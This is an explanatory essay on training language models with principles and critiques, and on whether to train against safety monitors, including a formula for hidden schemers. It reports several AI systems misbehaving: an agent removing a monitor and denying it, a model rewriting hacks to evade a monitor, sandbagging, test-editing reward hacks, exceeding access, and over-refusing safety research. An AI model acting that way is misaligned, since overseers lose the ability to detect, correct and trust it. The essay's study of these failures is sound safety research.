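The finished model was almost never evasive, and usually engaged with sensitive questions and explained its objections. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often replied to such questions with a line like "I can't answer that", because the workers who labelled its training data had rewarded those replies. But part of the finished model's lead comes from a change in the test. The team had told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the earlier assistant's training data dated from before that instruction.

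Models trained with too much reinforcement learning became harsh with users, or added stock reassurance to most of their answers to hostile prompts, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model evidently scored such phrases highly, so the models repeated them whether or not they suited the conversation. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

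The team also tested whether the critique was necessary by having models revise their answers without criticising them first. It scored both kinds of revision with a preference model trained on human judgements of harm. Small models' revisions were clearly less harmful when they followed a critique. For large models, the critique made almost no difference to the revisions, though it never made them more harmful. The researchers found that many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were usually better than the original answers, so it could apparently improve an answer without correctly identifying what was wrong with it.

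This comparison measures only the quality of the revisions. The team never trained a model on the critiques, so the comparison can't show whether a model learns more from training data that includes them.

### What the model gets to see

After the last revision, the software pairs the user's request with the revised answer and discards everything in between, including the first answer, the principle and the critique, much as context distillation discards the prompt. In the reinforcement learning stage, the principle affects the label but is not part of what the assistant learns to write.

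The 2022 version of Constitutional AI taught a model principles only indirectly, by training it on answers that the principles had shaped. Some reasons still reached the model because the revised answers contained them. The wifi answer, for example, repeats both points from the critique, privacy and the law. A model trained on many such answers learns to give users reasons for refusing, but it gets no practice in weighing those reasons before it decides.

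OpenAI makes the same criticism, noting that Constitutional AI uses its principles only to generate labels, so the trained model never learns their content. OpenAI's own method, deliberative alignment, keeps more of this material in training.

| Stage | Written or used to make each example | Kept as training data |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, fine-tuning | Request, first answer, principle, critique, revision | Request, revision |
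| Constitutional AI, preference labels | Request, two answers, principle, choice | Request, two answers, choice |
| Deliberative alignment, fine-tuning | Request, safety policy, chain of thought, answer | Request, chain of thought, answer |

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI developed deliberative alignment for its o-series, models that produce a long chain of thought. The method starts with a model trained to be helpful on data unrelated to safety. For each request, software adds the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy to the system prompt. The model reasons about the request, often referring to the policy, and then answers. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then removes the policy from the prompts of the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them.

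If *x* is the request, *c* the chain of thought and *r* the answer, this fine-tuning minimises

−log *p*θ(*c*, *r* | *x*) = −log *p*θ(*c* | *x*) − log *p*θ(*r* | *x*, *c*).

The first term on the right trains the model to produce the reasoning from the request alone. Since the reasoning refers to a policy that is no longer in the prompt, the model has to memorise the policy's content. The second term trains it to give an answer that follows from the reasoning. Constitutional AI's fine-tuning has only one term, −log *p*θ(*r* | *x*), which trains the model to produce the answer directly from the request.

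Reinforcement learning follows here too, and the same judge supplies the reward. People don't need to write any of the reasoning or the answers.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request to its o1 model, written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The user asks for a porn-site payment method that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, recalls what the policy says about helping people break the law, and concludes that the user is trying to trick it. It answers with a one-sentence apology and refusal.

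That refusal gives the user no reason, and it is close to the kind of reply that Bai and colleagues tried to get rid of. Constitutional AI trains the model to include its reasons in the answer, while deliberative alignment trains it to reason before answering and may leave the user with a bare refusal.

In December 2024, OpenAI compared o1 with three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It used one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and one test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. o1 achieved a better trade-off than the other models between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. This was a strong result, but we can't tell from it how much the policy contributed. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length and the other models mostly answered at once, so o1 might have done better with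 any sort of safety data.

### Smaller models and stricter comparisons

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) provides a closer comparison. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to draft an answer, check whether the draft is safe, and only then reply. This is a form of self-critique training that keeps the critique in the training examples. One version used examples from the same collection of jailbreaks as a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over eight test conditions, most of which involve a different kind of jailbreak.

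| Training | Number of examples | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.45 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 262,000 | 0.75 |
| Draft and check, same collection | 63,000 | 0.82 |
| Draft and check, wider mix of jailbreaks | 80,000 | 0.90 |

Training with the check did better than ordinary fine-tuning while using a quarter of the data, which supports OpenAI's claim that reasons help a model learn more from each example. In one of the eight conditions, however, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.98 and the version with the check only 0.81. Using a wider mix of jailbreaks also helped slightly more than adding the check, so varied examples still mattered. The best version handled 95% of harmless requests correctly in tests of needless refusal, so it did not score well by refusing everything.

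Deliberative alignment has had more mixed results on small models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six student models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. None had been built for long reasoning, so the students were trained on chains of thought written by seven larger or more specialised reasoning models. OpenAI's version instead trains the model on its own reasoning.

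Larger teachers wrote safer answers but didn't reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers did lasting damage to their students' other abilities. When the 14-billion-parameter student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by 48% to 57%. Training on another model's reasoning also passes on the quality of that reasoning, even in subjects unrelated to safety.

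The students learned to reason about safety in the style of their teachers, but sometimes gave a harmful answer anyway. Pathmanathan and Huang had each student answer every harmful request eight times. In many of the cases where a single attempt had produced a harmful answer, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The students evidently had the knowledge to respond safely but did not always use it. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) proposes repeated sampling as a way to distinguish this problem from a lack of knowledge.

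To find out where the harmful answers came from, the researchers measured how far each student had moved from its original version, using the average KL divergence over the tokens of an answer:

(1/*L*) Σₜ KL( *p*_trained(· | *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ *p*_original(· | *y*₍<ₜ₎) ),

where *L* is the length of the request and answer together. The divergence was lower for harmful answers. The authors conclude that the student falls back on habits it had before training. There is a duller explanation for part of the pattern. Safety training mostly changes how a model refuses, so refusals would differ most from the original model's text even if the harmful answers had some other source.

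The finding was useful in either case. The researchers compared the internal activity of the trained and original models at the end of each of eight answers, and picked the answer where the activity differed most. This cut successful attacks by between 28% and 35% on three tests, and it still helped after reinforcement learning. Picking the answer the model was most confident about made attacks succeed more often. The comparison method lowered scores on mathematics by 7.6% and on general knowledge by 11.4%, and it requires eight answers to each request. It also corrects answers at runtime, so the students still needed runtime correction after training that was supposed to build it in.

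In this study, the same guard model, Llama Guard 3, filtered the training data, supplied the reward and graded the results. That overlap could make the trained students look safer than they were. It can't easily explain their failures, because the guard used to train them classified those answers as unsafe.

### Why the companies want to teach reasons

Anthropic's 2022 constitution consisted of 16 principles, which Bai and colleagues acknowledged they had chosen in an ad hoc way. In January 2026 the company published a constitution of more than 35,000 tokens, most of which explains how Claude should weigh competing considerations. Nolan (2026) described the change in *Fortune* as a move from a simple list of principles, such as picking the least racist or sexist response, to teaching the model why it should act in certain ways.

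Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) argues for explaining reasons mainly because rules may not cover situations that nobody foresaw. The company wants Claude to understand the considerations well enough to write the rules itself and to find the best action where a rule would fail. It compares Claude to an experienced professional whom an employer trusts to use judgement instead of a checklist. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, but says it tries to explain its reasoning for these too, and hopes that Claude will agree with it.

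Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, both to generate synthetic data and to rank responses. The 2022 method used its principles at the same two points, but the model is now also trained on the text itself. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that this document was part of the model's training. So OpenAI's complaint that the specification is lost before training ends no longer applies to Claude.

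OpenAI gives a similar reason for revising the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The company says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that models now take more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn these values and will share results later.

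Until it does, the revision is evidence of what OpenAI wants, not of what its training achieves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes the company's concession that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents would also teach different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's values as rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of good character. His main complaint about the new Spec is that in many of its examples, every relevant principle supports the same answer. Such examples don't help with hard cases, where the principles conflict.

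A general problem with training on reasons is that several reasons can support the same answer. Privacy, the law and ordinary politeness all count against helping someone hack into a neighbour's wifi, so an explanation that mentions only privacy fits the refusal no better than the others would, and a model could learn to write any of them. A request to recover the wifi password of an elderly parent who has asked for help is more informative, because the network still belongs to someone else but the access is authorised. If the training data include both cases, with the reasoning for each, the stated reasons have to explain why the model should help in one case and not the other.

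### Learning to recite

Critics of this approach object that a model may learn to write reasons without using them to reach its answers. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the text of its examples, and the loss doesn't measure whether the stated reasons caused the answer.

There are signs that this happens. Bai and colleagues' over-trained models told users that they were valued, because the phrase earned a high score. In Pathmanathan and Huang's study, the student models wrote plausible safety reasoning and then complied with harmful requests. Claude can reproduce its constitution, which shows that the text is in its weights, but a model could recite a document perfectly without the document affecting any of its decisions.

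Supporters can reply that recitation is useful in a model that reasons before it answers, because writing down the relevant part of a policy affects the answer much as including it in the prompt would. On this view, deliberative alignment teaches a model to prompt itself, which can make it safer even if it doesn't understand the policy in any deeper sense. This argument doesn't apply to the 2022 version of Constitutional AI, in which any reasons are part of the answer and often come after the model has begun to refuse.

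The disagreement is then about whether the written reasoning controls the answer. A tester could check by replacing the sentence in which the model concludes that a request breaks the law with one saying it doesn't, then letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably didn't control it. Changing the facts, as with the forgotten wifi password, should also change both the reasoning and the answer. Scores on a standard set of jailbreaks are little help here. Refusal is the right answer to nearly every request in the set, so a model can score well whether or not its reasoning controls its answers.

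The students' inconsistency is evidence against the more optimistic view, at least for small models. If a student reasons about safety every time it gets the same request but answers safely only some of the time, something other than the policy also affects its answer.

### A critic with the same faults

In Constitutional AI, the same model writes the initial answer, the critique and the revision. If the model has wrongly learned that a dangerous mixture of cleaning products is harmless, it may recommend the mixture, miss the error in its critique and keep the advice in its revision. That answer then goes into the training data as a corrected output.

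The loop works because many faults come from a model's failure to use knowledge it already has. The helpful-only model had learned to answer requests without considering problems such as invasion of privacy, but when the software prompted it for a critique, it identified hacking into a neighbour's wifi as one. A critique can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives 100 bad answers, 50 because it failed to apply something it knew and 50 because it believed something false. Revising the answers using the model's own critiques fixes 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. This halves the number of bad answers, but false beliefs now account for 45 of the 50 that remain. A second round at the same rates fixes only about 9 more. Repeating the critique therefore gives diminishing returns, and a developer who measures progress with the same critic will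 miss most of the remaining faults.

Bai and colleagues reduced this risk in their evaluation by using human judges, and preference models trained only on human judgements. On these measures, the revisions' harmlessness scores rose in each of the four rounds, although their helpfulness scores fell. They also found that larger models were better at picking the less harmful of two answers, and predicted that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival preference models trained on human feedback. But they said that using AI to supervise AI requires the supervisor to become more capable along with the model it supervises and to stay committed to the same goals. The goals matter because a more capable critic with the wrong goals would write more persuasive critiques in favour of the wrong revisions.

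A developer can use a different model as the critic, since two models trained on different data are less likely to make the same factual errors. This brings back the problems of training on another model's text, which were severe when the teacher was weak. Models from different companies may also have learned from much of the same internet text, so their mistakes can still overlap.

Giving the critic better information avoids some of these problems. The detector in Wildflare GuardRail compared the answer with the supplied text, so it could detect that the Rolling Stones had not formed in 1988. A critic given only a principle, such as "be accurate", would have had to rely on its own knowledge of the band. Deliberative alignment also gives both the model and the judge the written policy. The policy sets out what OpenAI forbids, but they must still recognise a forbidden request. A single judge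 both filters the examples and supplies the reward, so any request it misreads affects the training twice.

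## The case for keeping guardrail signals out of training

If a judge model chooses the training examples or sets the reward, its later verdicts are poor evidence that the training worked. Some researchers therefore want developers to keep their most important monitors out of training entirely. They can accept that training on corrections improves a model's scores, but they worry that the scores may improve for the wrong reason and that nobody will be able to tell.

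There are two arguments for keeping guardrail signals out of training. The first is that training on a monitor's verdicts selects for failures the monitor can't see. The second is that the developer loses the monitor as a way to check whether the training worked, which is a problem even if it worked perfectly.

Researchers usually make both arguments about scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing aims its developers don't want. Developers can check a factual claim, such as the year the Rolling Stones formed, against other sources, but a monitor may provide their only evidence of scheming.

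### How training can favour hidden failures

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, expresses the selection argument as a small mathematical model. It assumes that a training process could produce three types of AI model:

- An aligned model behaves as its developers want and doesn't deceive them.
- A detectable schemer is misaligned, and the monitor catches it at least some of the time.
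- A hidden schemer is misaligned in ways that evade the monitor.

Let P(A), P(D) and P(H) be the probabilities of getting each type if the developer doesn't train against the monitor. They add up to 1. Now suppose that training against the monitor eliminates every detectable schemer and favours neither of the other types. The probability of a hidden schemer becomes

P′(H) = P(H) / (P(A) + P(H)).

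The denominator is less than 1, so hidden schemers become more likely. Aligned models become more likely too, because the two remaining types share the probability that belonged to the detectable schemers.

Supporters of training hope for more than this. They expect a model that learns not to scheme where the monitor is watching to scheme less elsewhere as well. The post measures that effect with a generalisation coefficient, R, which compares the ratio of aligned models to hidden schemers after training with the ratio before it:

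R = [P′(A) / P′(H)] ÷ [P(A) / P(H)].

R is above 1 if training favours aligned models, perhaps because the monitor reads the model's internal activity and is hard to fool. It is below 1 if training favours hidden schemers, perhaps because the monitor is easy to fool and the model earns rewards by fooling it. Since only two types remain after training, P′(A) and P′(H) add up to 1, which gives

P′(H) = P(H) / (P(H) + R × P(A)).

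For hidden schemers not to become more likely, this denominator must be at least 1, which is also the sum of P(A), P(D) and P(H). Subtracting P(H) from both sides leaves R × P(A) ≥ P(A) + P(D), or

R ≥ 1 + P(D) / P(A).

In the post's numerical example, a developer has several checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, such as rejected release candidates. The developer runs each one on situations from real use, and the monitor flags 60% of the checkpoints as schemers. The monitor can't sort the rest into aligned models and hidden schemers, so the developer assumes that models at this level of ability have at most a 10% chance of being hidden schemers. That leaves at least 30% for aligned models, so R must reach 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3.

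| | Aligned | Detectable schemer | Hidden schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training against the monitor | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Training, R = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Training, R = 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Training, R = 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Training, R = 6 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

With little evidence that training generalises well enough to reach 3, the developer in the example decides against it.

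Counterintuitively, the formula implies that a developer whose monitor catches more schemers should be more reluctant to train on what it catches. If the chance of a hidden schemer stays at 10%, R needs to be only about 1.13 when the monitor flags 10% of checkpoints, but 9 when it flags 80%. The post argues that although extra examples may show the model more clearly what to avoid, they also show it in more detail which failures the monitor can detect. A large number of examples from one checkpoint may still help, but examples from many checkpoints suggest that the training process often produces schemers, some of which could become hidden under pressure.

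### What the formula leaves out

The condition on R concerns only the chance of a hidden schemer. In the example, training with R = 1 raises that chance from 10% to 25% but cuts the chance of any schemer, hidden or detectable, from 70% to 25%. Whether training is better depends on how much more harm a hidden schemer does than a detectable one. Suppose a hidden schemer does one unit of harm on average and a detectable one does a smaller amount, *h*, because the monitor stops much of what it attempts. Expected harm is 0.6*h* + 0.1 without training and 0.25 with it, so training is better if *h* is above 0.25.

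The post describes two cases in which developers might still train on guardrail signals. If they were about to hand control of everything to an AI system, even a detectable schemer could be catastrophic, so they might want to remove as many schemers as possible. They might also train on the signals if they were confident that they could contain a hidden schemer and only wanted fewer attacks.

The boundary between the types is also less clear than the formula suggests. One reader of the post pointed out that whether a monitor catches a schemer probably depends on effort, clues and luck. The reader added that nobody can knowingly build a hidden schemer to practise on, since a schemer that researchers can identify isn't hidden. Another reader suspected that models become hidden schemers gradually, after a period in which a monitor could catch them. If so, training against the monitor during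 that period could turn them into hidden schemers. The formula can represent this only as a low value of R.

A real model may also fit none of the three types. It might be honest about medicine, cheat detectably at programming and cheat undetectably at something else. The same arithmetic looks much less alarming when applied to a single model's answers. Suppose 90% of answers are good, 8% are bad and flagged, and 2% are bad and missed. Filtering out the flagged answers raises the share of missed faults from 2% to about 2.2%, but the total share of bad answers falls from 10% to 2.2%. An R of 1.09 is enough to prevent that small rise.

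That calculation suits filtering better than reinforcement learning, in which a model can discover new ways past a guardrail as well as inherit old ones. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released to a small set of customers, gives some idea of how many such ways there may be. Anthropic tests a monitor that checks for reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The monitor caught about 90% of a set of realistic hacks often enough to rate them as severe problems. The hacks it missed included doing only the graded part of a task and stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

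Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. After a single attempt, the monitor still rated every hack as severe. When the model had up to ten rounds, with five versions in each, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't train its models against the monitor, so the reassurance depends on keeping to that policy. The test also involved rewriting records rather than training a model, so it doesn't show how quickly training would find the same gaps.

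Nobody knows how to measure R reliably. The post suggests building several monitors whose errors are unrelated, training against some and testing with the others, but warns that the result might not hold in untested situations. It also acknowledges that the framework replaces an intuitive judgement about whether to train with one about how well the training will generalise.

A commenter on the post argues that developers can't make even this estimate, because they don't have enough independent monitors that they trust. In the commenter's view, probes and other methods of reading a model's internal activity aren't good enough yet. The commenter also expects that companies will have an incentive to declare success, and that outsiders will struggle to disprove the claim once training has made the most obvious monitor useless. The commenter recommends keeping monitors as far from training as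 possible by default.

The author answered that keeping guardrail signals out of training can't be right for every failure. Some failures happen often and do little harm each time, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could. Watching the same failure repeatedly gains little, and training it away lets people use the model for safety research with more confidence. This exception seems reasonable where people can check the work in some other way. It is harder to defend if only the monitor can detect the failure, because a drop in detections could then mean that the model has learned to hide it.

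### Losing the measuring instrument

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad answers and flags 8% of everything a model writes. The developer can infer that about 10% of the answers are bad. After the developer trains the model against the monitor, the monitor flags only 1%. That same 1% could mean that 1.25% of answers are bad, if the monitor still catches 80% of them, or that 5% are bad, if training has taught the model to avoid detection and the monitor now catches only 20%.

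Anthropic calls the general problem "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A model trained directly on a safety test might do well on that test and nowhere else. The company adds that developers can cause a similar problem without training on the test, by repeatedly adjusting the training process until the results look good.

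Keeping a monitor's signal out of training has benefits besides checking one model. The post about scheming monitors suggests that developers might keep detectable schemers to demonstrate the danger to other people. They might also study how often detectable scheming occurs as a clue to how often hidden scheming does. But the post rejects one popular reason not to train, that the monitor can catch schemers during deployment instead. If R is high enough, training does not make hidden schemers more likely, and it eliminates the schemers that the monitor would have caught.

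The chain of thought is the instrument researchers most want to protect. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), who lead work on severe AI risks at Google DeepMind, describe a "tentative industry consensus" that it is worth preserving. They acknowledge that models often give reasons that don't match how they reached an answer, but they say this mostly happens on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write its reasoning down. They argue that on hard tasks it does need to, so anything the model must work out to cause serious harm should appear in the text.

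Even if a model has to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to read it. Shah and Farquhar attribute the readability of today's chains of thought to the models' early training on human language. Later training could make them less readable. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

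The third position therefore conflicts with some methods for building corrections into the model. The Qwen team trained its model directly on a reward from a monitor of the model's reasoning, and deliberative alignment trains on reasoning that a judge has approved. A comment on a Redwood Research article suggests that this kind of fine-tuning could teach a model to make its reasoning look nice, even if it would otherwise have reasoned openly about misbehaving. A developer who uses these methods to teach a model good reasons also changes the reasoning they want to use as evidence.

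Penalising only a model's answers may not be enough to protect its chain of thought, either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori et al., 2025) found in small experiments that penalising something in the answers could also remove it from the reasoning.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* disagrees, arguing that developers should probably use some monitors in training, and perhaps many. Any training signal is only a stand-in for what people want. The main way to avoid stand-ins entirely would be to write the goal directly into the model, which would require a deep understanding of its internal workings. On this view, developers need to decide which signals to use in training and which to save for evaluation.

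### Policies between using every signal and using none

A developer can act on a monitor's warning without training on the examples it flagged. Anthropic says it never trains directly against its alignment audits or the monitors it runs during reinforcement learning and on models in use, but that their findings influence training indirectly. It considers new training examples a reasonable remedy for simple faults such as refusing too often. If the model has found a flaw in a reward, the remedy is to fix the reward. For subtler problems, such as a model resorting to blackmail, the company wants to understand the cause before it changes anything.

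One such problem was that Claude refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between two sets of training data, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It corrected the imbalance without adding any safety research requests to the data. Any improvement on those requests is therefore better evidence that the cause was fixed than if the model had been trained on them. Anthropic hasn't tried to correct some other behaviour, including whistleblowing, because it hasn't done enough work to find the cause.

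Developers can also go back to an earlier point in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training environments, the simulated tasks on which the model trains.

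Changing the environments matters as much as restarting. As one reader of the post about scheming monitors observed, restarting whenever a monitor detects scheming is close to a perfect version of the filter in the formula. A developer who reran the same process until the monitor flagged nothing would end up with the 25% chance of a hidden schemer from the worked example, even without training on a flagged answer. Fixing an environment that rewards cheating can make each run more likely to produce an aligned model.

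Anthropic also added environments to Mythos Preview's training after early users inside the company saw it gain access it shouldn't have had and delete things while cleaning up. The environments penalise this behaviour and give no reward for finishing the task, because a model rewarded for finishing might learn to do the same things more secretly.

Another policy is to use some monitors in training and reserve others for testing. Anthropic compares its version to splitting data into training, validation and test sets. It holds out its monitors, audits and checks on real use as the final test. When one of these detects a problem, staff build a small, fixed test that recreates it and use that test to compare remedies. The training data for the remedy come from a third source, different from both the fixed test and the held-out checks.

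Held-out monitors are useful only if their mistakes differ from those of the monitors used in training. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of bad answers, and training removes everything the first one catches. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will still catch 80% of the bad answers that remain. But if the second is a close copy of the first, it will catch almost nothing, and the developer will wrongly conclude that training worked. A held-out monitor also loses its value if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the monitor stops flagging answers, since that selects for bad answers it misses.

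After several of its models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from a test environment. In evaluations, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company modified the version it uses in reinforcement learning so that models would have no incentive to evade it. Removing that incentive completely is hard because, even if the model is not penalized for a blocked attempt, an escape that the classifier misses could still help it finish the task and earn the reward.

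Both policies work only if developers know which signals reached the model, so developers also need to keep a record. The record should cover filters and reward programs as well as monitors, and track data from one model to the next, since a new model may learn from an older one's output.

### Laboratories' policies and their lapses

Anthropic's stated policy is not to train against any monitor that reads a model's chain of thought or internal activity. The company's April update listed two exceptions for Mythos Preview. Filters with possible access to chains of thought had helped select some of the fine-tuning data, which came from earlier models. More seriously, a technical error had given reward programs access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (practice attempts). These episodes involved operating software through its on-screen interface, office work,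 and some science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also lists a separate error that exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had also had its chains of thought exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, sees these incidents mainly as a warning about Anthropic's procedures. Anthropic's case that the models were safe did not rely much on chains of thought, but a company that fails to keep one signal out of training may also fail to keep out others that matter more.

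In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month to rebuild the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and restored them only after fixing them. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

The company's next risk report, in August, gave estimates for more models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes them.

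| Model | Training episodes with exposed chains of thought |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These are lower bounds, and Anthropic admits that it has several times believed it had removed almost every leak and then found more. As Mowshowitz reads the report, the company thinks the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. According to a story carried by Webull, new controls are meant to bring the figure below 0.1%.

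Another lapse described in the August report involved a dataset meant to teach models to report their own bad behaviour. Each example showed the behaviour followed by the model's report of it. Because of a bug, training treated both parts as text to imitate, so the model learned to misbehave as well as to report misbehaviour. At that stage, it continued misbehaviour that someone else had written into its replies about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a similar point. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before the mistake. Any developer who trains on both corrections and the original faults runs the same risk.

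OpenAI found a similar leak in its own training in 2026, using a new system that automatically searches past training runs for exposed chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the company's account. Judge models that helped set the reward had been able to read the chain of thought, and for GPT-5.4 Thinking they scored 1.5% of the episodes. OpenAI concluded that this probably did little damage, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the judges' scores, and a test of how well monitors could read the models' reasoning gave steady results throughout the affected training.

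The reviewer mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The reviewer also describes how serious damage could have escaped notice. Suppose the model had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the judge had marked it down each time. That would be about 15 episodes per million overall, too few to show up in OpenAI's measurements, but in a training run of this size it might still be enough to teach the model not to mention such wishes. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%.

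If it did, monitors could probably still catch the model planning a harmful act, because the model would need to reason about what to do. But developers would lose an earlier warning, the model's occasional mention of aims they didn't know it had. The review adds that models can also pick up unreadable reasoning from older models whose outputs they train on, and that this may do more damage than the small accidental leak.

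Redwood Research argues that such leaks are easy to find. Checking exactly what the reward program received in 100 random episodes would have had a better than 99.9% chance of revealing Anthropic's error, which affected 8% of episodes. The same check would have only about a 1% chance of finding a leak that affected one episode in 10,000. To find leaks that rare, a developer can change only the chain of thought in many episodes and see whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that one person would need a couple of weeks to set up a process that catches most faulty environments before training.

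## Does the model learn the rule or the filter's blind spots?

Training on answers that passed a filter makes a model more likely to write answers that pass. Whether its answers also improve depends on what the filter misses and whether it keeps missing the same things.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them bad. The filter catches 90 of the bad ones and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 good ones. That leaves 10 bad answers and 882 good ones. The pass rate, *Z*, is 0.892, and the share of bad answers falls from 10% to 1.1%.

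Fine-tuning on the answers that passed trains the model toward its original distribution restricted to those answers, with each probability divided by *Z*. By the filtering formula from earlier, this target's KL divergence from the original distribution is −log *Z*, or about 0.11 here, which is a small change for removing nine tenths of the bad answers.

The result of training on the passed answers depends on why the filter missed the other ten bad ones. If its misses are systematic, it will let the same kinds of bad answer through every time. A student model that copies the passed set exactly will still give bad answers 1.1% of the time, but it will never set off the filter. The developer will see flags drop from 108 per thousand answers to none. A second round of filtering will remove nothing, so *Z* is 1, −log *Z* is 0, and the student has nothing more to learn from this filter.

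If the filter's misses are random, it catches 90% of every kind of bad answer. The student's next 1,000 answers include about 11 bad ones. The filter catches ten, and the share of bad answers falls to about 0.1%. Each further round cuts that share by roughly 90%.

A real filter probably makes both kinds of mistake. If five of the ten missed answers were in a blind spot and the filter missed the other five by chance, a second round would cut the share of bad answers to about 0.6%. Nearly all of those would be in the blind spot, and more rounds would hardly help.

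This arithmetic assumes that the student copies its training data perfectly, that users keep making the same kinds of request, and that the filter doesn't change. Real training also affects answers that never appeared in the data. A student that stops giving the bad answers the filter flags may give fewer or more of those the filter misses. The coefficient R is meant to capture this uncertainty for schemers.

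Reinforcement learning departs furthest from these assumptions because it makes whatever earns the most reward more frequent, rather than aiming to copy examples. If the bad answers the filter missed earn more reward than the good ones, and each stage of training doubles their odds, the ratio of 10 bad answers to 882 good ones becomes 1,280 to 882 after seven stages.

### How a small leak grew

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Countdown-Code*. They gave models a puzzle that involved combining a few numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test, so it could pass the test without solving the puzzle. A separate program, which played no part in training, checked whether the arithmetic was right.

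The team collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The filter couldn't remove the hacks because they passed the test.

Models fine-tuned on this data almost never cheated at first. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for passing the test, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters came to cheat in more than 96% of its answers. Without the fine-tuning, the same model did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, and only two of the eight models tested did.

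Some models were less affected. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly cheated after fine-tuning on the same data, and cheating in two smaller models stayed below 20%. To see whether smaller models needed more bad examples, the team built sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. A higher share made cheating start earlier in all three models tested. In one model, cheating eventually reached about 80% whatever the share.

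The data also influenced how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen model interfered with the test, while a smaller model that had discovered cheating during reinforcement learning changed the puzzle. A few bad examples had apparently taught the Qwen model a particular way to cheat, and reinforcement learning then made it routine.

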